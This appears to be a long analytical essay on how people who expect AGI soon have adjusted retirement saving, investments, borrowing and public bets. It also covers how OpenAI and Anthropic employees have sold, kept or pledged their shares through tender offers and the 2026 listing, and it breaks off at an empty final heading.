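Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, recommended that people who save less give away much of the difference while donations can still help. One respondent to the EA Forum thread on shorter timelines had done so, making their first gifts to AI-specific work, at MIRI and the research group Epoch. They ruled out any organisation doing significant work to make AI more capable.

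Other changes in the thread were small and personal. A 34-year-old stopped buying supplements meant to slow ageing, because they wouldn't notice the effects for decades, and wanted to visit some climbing crags while they still could. Another respondent said they ate slightly less carefully. But one person was as focused on longevity as ever, because they might need a healthy body for longer if AI progress slowed.

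Kaufman had also become a bit more willing to put up with problems in his wrists and other joints, because future medicine might treat them better. He wondered whether buying solar panels had been a mistake, since they tied up money he might want for something else.

Most of these choices, apart from delaying children, are easy to reverse. One parent in the thread had put off having a second child indefinitely after their AGI timeline shortened in 2020, and wrote that they and their wife could already have had one.

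### Shelters and food stores

Business Insider's 2025 report was mainly about people preparing for an AI disaster. Holistic News describes one of them, an AI researcher whom the reporter called "Henry" at his request. He saw roughly a 50% chance that AI would become advanced enough within a few years to threaten humanity. He wanted to build a shelter with high-quality air filters and three years' worth of food to protect himself from pathogens made with AI's help. Holistic News doesn't report that he had built it.

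Two other people in the report sold ways to prepare. The founder of Fønix, a startup, offered shelters against pathogens for $39,000 each, with the first deliveries due in 2026. The entrepreneur James Norris had built what he called a survival sanctuary at an undisclosed location in Southeast Asia and offered to help others create their own. Norris has at least acted on his fear, but both men profit if other people share it, so their warnings are weaker evidence of what they privately expect. We also can't tell from the prices how many people bought.

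Cheaper preparation may be more common. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios*, another forum post, suggests ordinary supplies such as water, food, blankets and torches, though its writer admits that these may make no difference after AGI. The writer had followed standard financial advice and planned to retire early, in ten or more years. If diagnosed with terminal cancer, they would, among other things, quit work at once and spend much more on experiences, but they were unsure how far to go in response to AI.

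Supplies of this kind are also poor evidence of a belief about AGI. In the essay about the London party, the writer recalled a housemate who filled a cupboard with soup in early 2020 because of Covid, on the advice of internet rationality forums. The same soup would help in many disasters, so an observer couldn't tell which one the housemate had in mind.

The report also included David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, who had slightly increased his savings because of AI, though he was wary of sensational predictions and thought like-minded communities in Silicon Valley could get stuck in extreme views. Haroon Choudery, a former Facebook analyst, believed he had only a few years left to build wealth for his family before AGI made work like his irrelevant. Bricken also expected AGI soon, but drew the opposite conclusion about how valuable money would be later.

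### Musk's advice

Elon Musk is often grouped with the people who have stopped saving. He said on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away" for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because saving wouldn't matter. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want.

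Musk was advising other people and didn't describe any change in his own saving. As the richest man in the world, he doesn't need a pension under any forecast. Dagens PS reports that Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, objected that greater wealth from AI doesn't guarantee that everyone will share in it. The columnist Allison Schrager replied that people save because the future is uncertain, and that nobody, including Musk, knows what it will be.

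### The cases by date

The table leaves out Musk and people who described only what they might do. It gives the date of the statement when the date of the act is unknown.

| Person | Date | Act | Reason given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues of a London alignment researcher | 2022 | Took the minimum pension | Doubted they would need it | Second-hand anecdote |
| EA Forum respondent | About end of 2022 | Opted out of workplace pensions | Shorter timelines | First-person, anonymous |
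| EA Forum respondent | About end of 2022 | Cut savings target from 70% of income to 30–50% | Savings would hardly matter if transformative AI came within ten years | First-person, anonymous |
| EA Forum respondent | About end of 2022 | Kept saving, but spent more freely | Timeline shortened by about 20 years | First-person, anonymous |
| Dan Hendrycks | May 2023 | Didn't pay into his 401(k) | Wanted accessible money in a catastrophe | Press quotation |
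| Sharon and Anton Korinek | May 2023 | Chose a costlier holiday, opened no college fund | Expected AI to be smarter than most humans | Press quotation |
| Jeff Kaufman | Early 2024 | Kept saving for retirement | May well need the money | First-person |
| LessWrong commenter, 41 | Early 2024 | Kept retirement accounts, preferred traditional contributions | Insurance in case AI progress stalls | First-person |
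| Trenton Bricken | By 2025 | Stopped saving for retirement | Everything will look different by the time he is 60 | Podcast remark, reported second-hand |
| David Thorstad | 2025 | Saved slightly more | Development of AI | Press interview, reported second-hand |
| James Norris | By 2025 | Built a refuge in Southeast Asia | Fear of extinction from AI | Press interview, reported second-hand |
| Nate Soares | August 2025, October 2026 | Doesn't save for retirement | Doesn't expect the world to be around | Press quotation and interview |
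| David Krueger | November 2026 | Does no retirement planning | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Press interview, reported second-hand |
| Roman Yampolskiy | November 2026 | Pays in the maximum | Would rather not be poor if humanity survives | Press interview, reported second-hand |
| Adam Gleave | November 2026 | Saves more | AI may eliminate jobs | Press interview, reported second-hand |
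| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Keeps planning for retirement | Security and peace of mind | Press interview, reported second-hand |
| Andreas Kirsch | November 2026 | Changed nothing | None reported | Press interview, reported second-hand |

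## Have individuals invested, borrowed or bet on AGI?

Most people in that table changed how much they saved. Some people who expect AGI soon have also said which shares they bought, whether they borrowed, or what they bet. The evidence is best for bets, because the two sides usually publish their terms, and worst for debt, which few people discuss in public.

### What the LessWrong investors held

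*How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* records a 2023 discussion in which Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked three people with experience in finance how to build a portfolio that would do well if AGI arrived. They were Will Eden, who invested in young biotech companies; Zvi Mowshowitz, who had spent two and a half years at the trading firm Jane Street; and Noah Kreutter, who had worked in quantitative finance for about four years.

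Kreutter's portfolio depended most on AGI. He owned individual shares, a lot of cash, and call options on share indices and on companies such as Microsoft. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. Someone who pays $10 for the right to buy at $120 makes $70 if the price reaches $200, and loses only the $10 if it never passes $120. Kreutter liked options because they gave him leverage without a lender who could seize his other assets. He had also bet against long-dated bonds, the trade that follows most directly from Chow and colleagues' argument about interest rates. That bet makes money when long-term rates rise.

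Mowshowitz owned shares in Microsoft, Google and Amazon, had some money in solar power, and had a fixed-rate mortgage. He avoided the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC because of the geopolitical risk, while Kreutter held TSMC almost entirely through options. Eden didn't list his own holdings. He recommended broad index funds, reasoning that a fund that tracks the whole market will own whichever companies win.

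Habryka ended the conversation planning to put about half his portfolio into broad index funds, 20% into a technology or AI fund, 3% to 5% into each of Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the chipmaking-equipment manufacturer ASML, and 2% to 5% into options. He had reason to be careful with options, because he had once run a pretend portfolio that followed every piece of stock advice LessWrong readers upvoted, and a bet against the truck maker Nikola grew to more than 60% of it. He then stopped checking for two months, and the options expired worthless.

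Habryka also asked the others about a list of shares in McCluskey's *Investing for a World Transformed by AI* (2023). McCluskey owned shares in eight semiconductor-related companies, several solar companies and four firms involved in power grids and solar farms. He was betting more on what AI would need than on the companies that build it. Ordinary investors had little choice at the time, since OpenAI and Anthropic were private.

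Others have given less detail. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2022, one person saw a decent chance of being dead within ten years and was investing in AI companies "broadly construed". Another favoured a broad index fund in case AI goes well and shares still pay but there is little or no basic income, an outcome they thought unlikely. Mowshowitz argued that investors should concentrate on futures in which money is valuable to them, because no portfolio helps if everyone dies. By that reasoning, someone who thinks extinction is likely can still sensibly hold shares in case it doesn't happen.

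### How did the investments do?

A later comment on *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* backtested Kreutter's suggested starting list, the same six companies Habryka planned to buy. Weighted by market value, they would have returned about 60% a year, far more than the S&P 500.

Another commenter, who had worked at a hedge fund, pointed out that a high return may just mean an investor took more risk. The usual way to adjust for risk is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of cash by how much the return fluctuates. The six shares had a ratio of 2.0, which had been the hedge fund's threshold for making a trade. The commenter thought this was good, but less impressive than a return of 60% a year sounds.

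An investor could have been right about AI and still done worse than someone who bought technology shares in general, because returns depended heavily on the choice of investment. Someone who looked up the AI index fund IRBO was puzzled to find that its largest holdings included the software company Splunk and Microstrategy, which holds a lot of bitcoin. IRBO returned 12% in 2024, while IYW, a general technology fund, had gained 34% by the time of the backtest.

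We don't know what the participants themselves earned. Mowshowitz owned three of the six shares and deliberately avoided a fourth. The backtest also leaves out Kreutter's options and his bet against bonds. One commenter estimated that betting against 30-year bonds through futures would cost about 2% a year if the world stayed normal, then found a paper with an estimate closer to 0.5%. At either rate, an investor who is right about AGI but ten years early could lose a lot of money while waiting.

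One reader who had moved part of their portfolio towards Habryka's plan reported being up 30% in less than four months, though readers who lost money had less reason to post.

The gains are also weak evidence that AGI is near. Nvidia profits when companies buy chips, and they may buy many for AI that never becomes general. Anyone with an ordinary index fund would have owned most of these companies without having a view on AGI.

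### Is it wrong to profit from AI companies?

Many of these investors think AI might kill everyone, yet they buy shares in the companies developing it. About a quarter of the 27 voters in Denkenberger's poll appeared to find this unacceptable. The main objection, which Mowshowitz makes in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, is that investment speeds up AI by giving AI companies more money and ambition. He advises against investing in any company that a lack of funds might hold back.

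He makes an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can spend. His AI shares in 2023 were all in companies on that list. He expected private shares in OpenAI or Anthropic to be cheap for anyone who could get them, but said he would not buy any until he understood the ethics better.

Eden added that someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, and the company gets nothing. This is true, but big technology companies also pay their staff partly in new shares, which can amount to several per cent of the company each year, so a higher share price makes hiring cheaper. Mowshowitz replied that money wasn't what limited these companies' hiring. Kreutter thought that billionaires should consider how their AI investments affect society, but that a 28-year-old technology worker could do very little harm this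 way.

I find no good reply to that point about scale among the objections, but the point doesn't address Habryka's other worry, about the investor's judgement. He knew people who wanted governments to restrict AI aggressively, which could badly hurt the value of AI shares. For this reason, he had been trying to persuade friends at AI companies to give up their shares. Mowshowitz wasn't worried about himself, because his AI shares were at best a small hedge against everything else he stood to lose. Nobody in the conversation had evidence on how large a holding has to be before it changes what someone believes.

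Some people also want to make money from AI to spend on making it safer. The participants discussed paying talented researchers not to build AGI and giving money to sympathetic politicians. Mowshowitz would have started with politics. These suggestions were for people who might become rich later. An investor who plans to donate in 2030 has to believe that the money will do more good then than now.

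### Who has borrowed?

Two web searches, one about mortgages and the other about debt and student loans, found nobody who had taken out an ordinary loan because they expected AGI soon. Neither search covered credit cards or margin loans, which brokers make against a customer's shares. People also rarely publish their debts, so some may have borrowed for this reason.

The closest case to borrowing on AGI is Mowshowitz's mortgage. He kept it because, he said, it was already a good trade and AI made it better. Kreutter said he would probably take out a cheap mortgage in a less expensive part of the United States if it were easy, but the logistics put him off.

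Recommendations are easier to find. According to an AI-generated abstract, *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) suggests that long-term, fixed-rate debt may pay off in an AGI-driven boom. The abstract doesn't mention any borrowing by Todd himself. In *Advice request: Homeownership*, an older LessWrong discussion, one participant gave a much simpler version of this advice, recommending a 30-year mortgage to anyone who saw a significant chance of a singularity within 30 years. The participant reasoned that the singularity would either wipe out the debt or make the borrower rich enough to repay it easily.

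This advice depends on the mortgage having a fixed rate. Suppose a homeowner has a mortgage fixed at 6%, and AI-driven growth pushes the interest on safe deposits up to 15%. She gains $9,000 a year before tax for every $100,000 she keeps in the bank instead of paying off the mortgage. With a variable rate, her payments would rise too and she would gain nothing.

The advice in *Advice request* doesn't consider that wages could collapse while the debt remains. Todd, who expects wages to collapse, recommends building up large savings as well as considering debt. A borrower with savings can keep paying the mortgage for some time without a salary.

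Margin loans are more dangerous, because their rates usually follow short-term interest rates. Eden gave the example of an investor who borrows as much as she owns and faces an interest rate of 50%. If she has $100,000 and borrows another $100,000, she owes $50,000 a year in interest. If her $200,000 of shares then fell by 75%, they would be worth $50,000 and she would still owe the $100,000 she borrowed.

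Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he has never met a person predicting doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks the lack of such borrowers shows that people who predict doom don't take their own view seriously.

Mowshowitz advises against large debts, except for a mortgage, and gives a good reason. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and intends to repay it if the world survives has to prepare for that now, so she can't safely spend much more than before. If she is wrong by a few years about when AGI will arrive, she may be in serious trouble.

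The consumption rule also supports Caplan's argument less than one might expect. With the values used earlier, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would borrow at up to about 10% a year after inflation, compared with 3% if she saw no such risk. Credit cards usually cost more than 10%, so even she would have little reason to run up a balance. Caplan's argument works better for cheap loans, but lenders limit those by income, and most people who can get a cheap mortgage already have reasons to want one.

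### Bets that work as loans

A normal bet on extinction is useless to the person who predicts it, because nobody can collect winnings after the world ends. In Caplan's solution, the optimist pays first, and the pessimist repays the money with something extra if the world survives.

Caplan's first bet of this kind was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is probably the best-known person to predict that AI will kill everyone. Caplan published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. If Caplan dies first, the money goes to his heirs. Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if they inherit more than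 $200 from him.

Yudkowsky's stated motive was to save the world rather than to make money. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record for that purpose.

Because Yudkowsky has the money for 13 years and then repays twice as much, the bet is a loan at a real interest rate r, where

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200

r = 2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year

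Caplan made the same calculation and regarded the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at higher rates he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than doom.

Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who invests in start-ups and cryptocurrency, has accepted much more expensive terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the larger of two bets. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation. Doubling the money in about 3.67 years implies a real interest rate of 20.8% a year.

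In 2026 Colbourn also bet with Caplan, who paid him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. The loan lasts less than four years, so the interest rate is at least 19% a year after inflation. According to Caplan, nobody else had tried to make this bet with him in the nine years since the first one, despite Yudkowsky's many followers.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Due if people survive | Implied real rate | Extinction risk at which the borrower breaks even |
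|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 at the end of 2027 | 20.8% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | at least 19% | about 40% |

The last column assumes that the borrower could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, the return Grilo used for global shares. At that rate, $200 in 2030 was worth $106 in 2017. Yudkowsky received $100, so he breaks even if the extinction risk is 6%. If he could earn only 3%, the risk would have to be 27% for him to break even. The first bet is compatible with a wide range of beliefs. Colbourn's bets require more pessimism, and he put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50%.

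### What do these bets reveal?

These bets are much weaker evidence of the borrower's P(doom) if he can also get an ordinary loan. He would have to repay either one if he survived, and neither if everyone died, so he should choose the cheaper one whatever his P(doom). One commenter on Grilo's post argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet because he could instead borrow €10,000 at a high interest rate and repay about €15,000 four years later.

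Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had only a small, irregular rental income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency, and already had one such loan, at about 10% interest. But he feared that the rate might rise above 15% and that he could lose his collateral.

He also expected his investments to more than double before the bet came due, if humanity survived. Anyone who expects such returns has a reason to borrow at 20.8% even if they think extinction is impossible. So the rate he accepted may reflect his confidence in start-ups and cryptocurrency as well as his fear of AI.

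Colbourn mainly wanted PauseAI to have the money while it could still reduce the risk, and to show publicly how serious he was. Several commenters thought the publicity justified a poor price. Another objected that betting for publicity makes bets worse evidence of what people believe. I think both are right. The bet is good evidence that Colbourn is very worried, but poor evidence of his exact probability.

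The bet is even weaker evidence of what the lender, Grilo, believes about human extinction. He puts the risk at about one in ten million a year, but he needed only a 60% chance of full repayment to expect a better return than from shares. Someone who thought extinction by the end of 2027 was 20% likely could have made the same bet, if they trusted Colbourn to pay.

Trust is a serious problem for these bets. A pessimist who expects to die has little reason to keep money for the repayment, and the lender can't easily force him to. If he locks the money away to reassure the lender, he gains nothing from the loan. Yudkowsky made this objection to Colbourn, and another commenter added that Colbourn would do better to donate the money than to lock up twice as much.

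Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell his rental house to pay. But he had heard that a contract secured on the house probably wouldn't be enforceable, and holding the money in escrow would tie it up. He would have preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the money, but he accepted that strangers had no reason to take his word for it. Several people offered to bet against him after Grilo's post, one for a six-figure sum.

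The interest rate has to compensate the lender for the risk of not being repaid in full. Grilo allowed for a 10% shortfall, which cuts his expected return from 20.8% to about 17% a year. A more suspicious lender would demand a higher rate, and an observer might then mistake distrust of the borrower for disagreement about AI.

Small stakes are a problem for the two bets with Caplan. Commenters at Econlib (2010) argued about this before either bet. One noted that $100 was less than half a day's pay for the people concerned, about the price of a nice family dinner, and that an academic's reputation was worth much more. Losing $200 in 2030 would hardly affect Yudkowsky, but many people would notice that he had been wrong. The €10,000 bet would matter financially to most people, though Colbourn's willingness to risk $250,000 suggests that it was modest for him.

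### Bets on growth

People who expect AGI to cause an economic boom can make ordinary bets, because they expect to be alive to collect. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has a 20-year bet of this kind on world output with Caplan, who describes it in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky believed his side would have lost over every previous 20-year period.

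The stakes in *Growth bet* (2026) are much larger than in any of the prepaid bets. The philosopher William MacAskill will pay the economist Benjamin Moll $10,000 if fast growth doesn't come, and will receive $40,000 if it does. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have separate bets with Andrew Ho at the same odds, each risking $25,000 to win $100,000. All the amounts rise with inflation.

Neither side pays in advance, so these bets don't include a loan, which makes the odds easier to interpret. At four to one, the believers break even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. They may need to be more confident than that, because they would win the money just as everyone was getting richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to MacAskill after the boom, he would break even at a chance of about 33%.

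## What have AI lab employees done with their shares?

These bets are worth far less than the shares that employees of AI companies own. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold stock for an average of about $11 million each. Companies and newspapers have published totals and prices for several sales, so we know much more about the amounts than we do for pensions or debt. But the totals don't show why any one person sold or kept their shares.

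### How staff receive shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, usually as stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option lets an employee buy a share in the company at a fixed price, called the exercise price. An RSU is a promise to hand over a share later, for which the employee pays only tax. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites an average exercise price of $2.89 for Anthropic's outstanding options, based on the prospectus the company had to file before selling shares to the public. At the offer price of $83, an average option would bring its owner about $80 before tax.

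Employees earn these rights gradually, which is known as vesting. Suppose an employer grants a new engineer 48,000 RSUs over four years. She might receive 12,000 shares after one year and 1,000 a month from then on. If she resigns after 18 months, she keeps 18,000 and loses the other 30,000. Private companies often add a second condition, such as a stock-market listing, so that staff don't owe income tax on shares they can't sell.

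Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because the company usually has to approve the buyer. Most employees therefore wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their shares to chosen buyers. After a listing anyone can trade the shares, but existing holders normally agree to a lock-up, a period during which they may not sell. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide by the wealth manager Aspiriant, discusses whether to exercise vested options before the listing, if the company allows it. Exercising them costs money and can bring forward a tax bill on shares that may later fall in value.

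Until an AI lab goes public, the company decides when employees can sell shares, how many they can sell and at what price. The size of a sale therefore depends on the company's rules as well as on how much employees want to sell.

### OpenAI's tender offers

The October 2025 sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Newsio (2025) reports that the company first planned to let employees sell $6 billion of shares, then raised the limit to $10.3 billion. Employees sold $6.6 billion, or 64% of the new limit. The buyers included the investment firm Thrive Capital and the Japanese group SoftBank.

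Current and former employees who had worked at OpenAI for at least two years could take part in the sale, according to Fortune (2025). Each could sell up to $30 million in shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI had tripled this limit from $10 million at investors' request, and that about 75 people reached it. For many who had joined after the launch of ChatGPT, this was the first chance to sell their shares.

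| OpenAI sale | Valuation | Sold | Permitted | Limit per person | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | $1.5 billion | not reported | probably $10 million | SoftBank |
| 2025, separate purchase | $300 billion | $1 billion | not reported | not reported | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $10.3 billion | $30 million | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | not reported | not reported | OpenAI |

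About 400 people were due to sell OpenAI shares in late 2024, at $210 each (Goldman, 2024). In August 2026, OpenAI bought employees' shares with its own money, at the valuation from its March funding round (Walter, 2026). OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing in June, but observers took the new offer as a sign that the listing wasn't imminent. Employees who agreed had more reason to sell in August than to wait.

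The valuation rose by 70% between the last two sales. The price of each share probably rose by less, since OpenAI raised $122 billion in between, but people who kept their stock in October 2025 had done well on paper. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who is among the largest holders, told a court that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. His stake was worth more than four times what all the October sellers received in total.

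### Why did staff sell less than they could?

OpenAI's employees sold about $3.7 billion less in shares than the October ceiling allowed. Poddar (2025), in *OpenAI valuation hits $500 billion as employees sell $6.6 billion in shares*, takes this as a sign of confidence in the company's growth. Employees who expect AGI soon might also keep their shares, since they have little reason to sell at a $500 billion valuation if they think the shares will triple.

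But the shortfall is measured against the ceiling, and employees sold 10% more than the original target of $6 billion. OpenAI raised the limit per person because investors wanted more shares, so some of the extra room probably reflected their demand. About 75 people sold the maximum and may have wanted to sell more. They sold about $2.25 billion in total, so everyone else sold an average of at most $8.3 million.

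Someone might stop selling at $8.3 million for reasons unrelated to AGI. She can pay off a house and may never need to work again, so more cash adds little to her security. She can also defer tax by keeping the rest of her shares. People who plan to donate have another reason to keep shares, because US donors can generally give away shares that have risen in value without paying tax on the gain. Mint reports that some of the October sellers put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and let her recommend grants later.

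But an employee with nearly all her wealth in one company has a strong reason to sell, particularly if she fears an AI crash. If most of the eligible staff were in that position, the unsold shares are fairly good evidence of optimism, though the evidence is weaker if they had already sold a lot in 2024 or to SoftBank at the $300 billion valuation.

Loyalty has less support as an explanation. It comes up in the coverage mainly as something OpenAI hoped to gain. Fortune's report on the completed sale suggests that letting staff sell could help OpenAI keep researchers whom Meta was courting with nine-figure pay packages, and Newsday describes the sale as designed to retain employees. Some employees may also have felt that selling the maximum would look bad, but nobody could distinguish them from optimists using the total.

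To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what fraction of their holdings people sold. Someone who sells $8 million of shares has almost cashed out if they held $9 million, but is still betting heavily on OpenAI if they held $80 million.

### Anthropic's tender offers

Anthropic's offer of May 2025 was much stricter. Current and former staff with two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion and was worth several hundred million dollars in total. Even an employee who was sure Anthropic would fail had to keep at least 80% of her shares, so nobody could infer her beliefs from what she kept.

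The next offer was far larger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the plan in early February, and Gülen (2026) put its expected size at $5 billion to $6 billion, depending on how many people were eligible. Anthropic completed the offer in April at $4.66 billion, or about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK, which cites the prospectus.

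That was between 7% and 22% less than expected. Tax and hopes of further growth could explain the shortfall, as they could at OpenAI, but the forecast may also have been too high. The published accounts give no formal ceiling or limit per person, so it isn't clear that staff turned down a chance to sell. Some sellers may not have been employees, because Anthropic opened the offer to selected shareholders, including staff.

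Seven months later, the shares sold in April were worth $14.9 billion at the offer price, more than three times what the sellers had received. Employees who sold in 2025 gave up even more per share. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German report on the listing, gives a price of $5.61 in early 2025, adjusted for a later share split. If the 2025 buyback used that price, an employee who sold the maximum of $2 million gave up shares worth about $30 million at the offer price. Selling may still have been sensible, since employees couldn't have known the offer price and the shares could have become worthless.

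OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). That is close to the sum of the sales described above. OpenAI's August offer brings the total to about $21 billion.

### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Existing holders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and Anthropic sold the rest, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

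The seven co-founders probably supplied nearly all of those 23.65 million shares. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, citing a calculation by the news site TechCrunch, reports that each planned to sell just over 3.3 million. Chief executive Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million, for about $280 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that he held 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options, so he sold about 1.4% of his stake. The other six had almost identical stakes.

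The co-founders had little need to sell more, whatever they expected, because $280 million, even after tax, is enough to live on comfortably if their remaining shares become worthless. The small percentage they sold is therefore weak evidence that they expect the shares to keep rising.

For other employees, the listing mattered more. At the end of June, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise prices, and vested options accounted for $50.1 billion of that. We can't tell how this wealth is divided among employees. Early employees presumably own far more than the rest, because the workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Most staff are therefore recent hires whose options have had little time to vest.

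Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. They may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results, according to Mint, or its annual results for 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The annual results fit better with the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which has a very large release of shares at that point. The dates and amounts below come from *Anthropic Aktie* and are maximums across several groups of shareholders.

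| Date | Shares that may become saleable |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| After the results for early 2027, or by 17 May 2027 | about 3 billion |

The founders, and shareholders with more than 0.5% of the company, must wait up to 365 days to sell most of their shares.

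It is unclear how much the December release will reveal about staff. Financial Express lists it among the releases that cover employees and certain other shareholders. But Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes it as a chance for investors who hold less than 0.5% to sell. If Gulf News is right, most employees won't have another chance to sell until the annual results.

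No total has been published for what staff sold on the first day. Selling all 315 million shares at the offer price would have raised $26 billion, more than all the tender offers at both companies combined. The price sellers got depended heavily on when they sold. The shares opened at $111.50, closed below $83 for the first time on 24 November and traded as low as $73.85 the next day, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). Investors feared that insiders were selling, but the fall is weak evidence of that because shares in Nvidia and other AI-related companies were falling in the same week.

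Once the two early windows have passed, most employees may sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many of its staff. This limits what outsiders can learn from later sales, because a sale in June may reflect what the employee believed in early spring. An employee who discovers in March that a new model is far more capable or dangerous than expected can't respond by selling in April.

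### What have they given away?

Each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. The pledges were worth $112 billion in total at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary statements of intent that the founders can revoke. The one specific gift KSL mentions is a donation to a savings programme for children, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one co-founder would make soon. KSL doesn't give its size.

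Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme that matches their donations of shares. The company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch.

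The match makes giving shares more attractive compared with selling them. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares at $83, charities receive 4,000 shares with the match, worth $332,000. If she sold them instead and paid a third in tax, she would keep about $55,000. Someone who cares only moderately about charity might accept that trade, so the high participation is weak evidence that staff expect money to lose its value soon.

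Pledging also gives employees influence within the company. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they receive special shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. These shares carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits.

Much of what Anthropic and its staff have announced hasn't reached any charity.

| Promise or transfer | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
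|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Revocable |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Many staff can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match | $53 billion | Anthropic has reserved over 550 million shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic has moved 847 million shares to the fund, which it owns |
| Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's stake | undisclosed | They moved it to a nonprofit in 2025 |

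TechCrunch estimated the values of employees' pledges, the match and the fund, apparently assuming a share price of about $95. At $83, the values would be about an eighth lower.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund but still controls them. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million, about 0.25% of its estimated value, for research on how AI affects workers. Anthropic's board may add more shares if the share price reaches certain levels, starting at about $124.50, but it doesn't have to.

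Tuna and Moskovitz are outside investors who fund the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson said they had moved their stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. This is the clearest case in the table of someone giving up their shares, though the nonprofit's name isn't public and it may not have spent any of the money.

For donors who expect AGI within a few years, the date of a gift can matter as much as its size. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that a sense of "extreme peril" should make AI donors feel more urgency than earlier donors did. He also said that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. Donor-advised funds could further delay money reaching charities, because an employee can give her shares to one in 2027 and recommend no grants for years.

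### When one company provides both salary and savings

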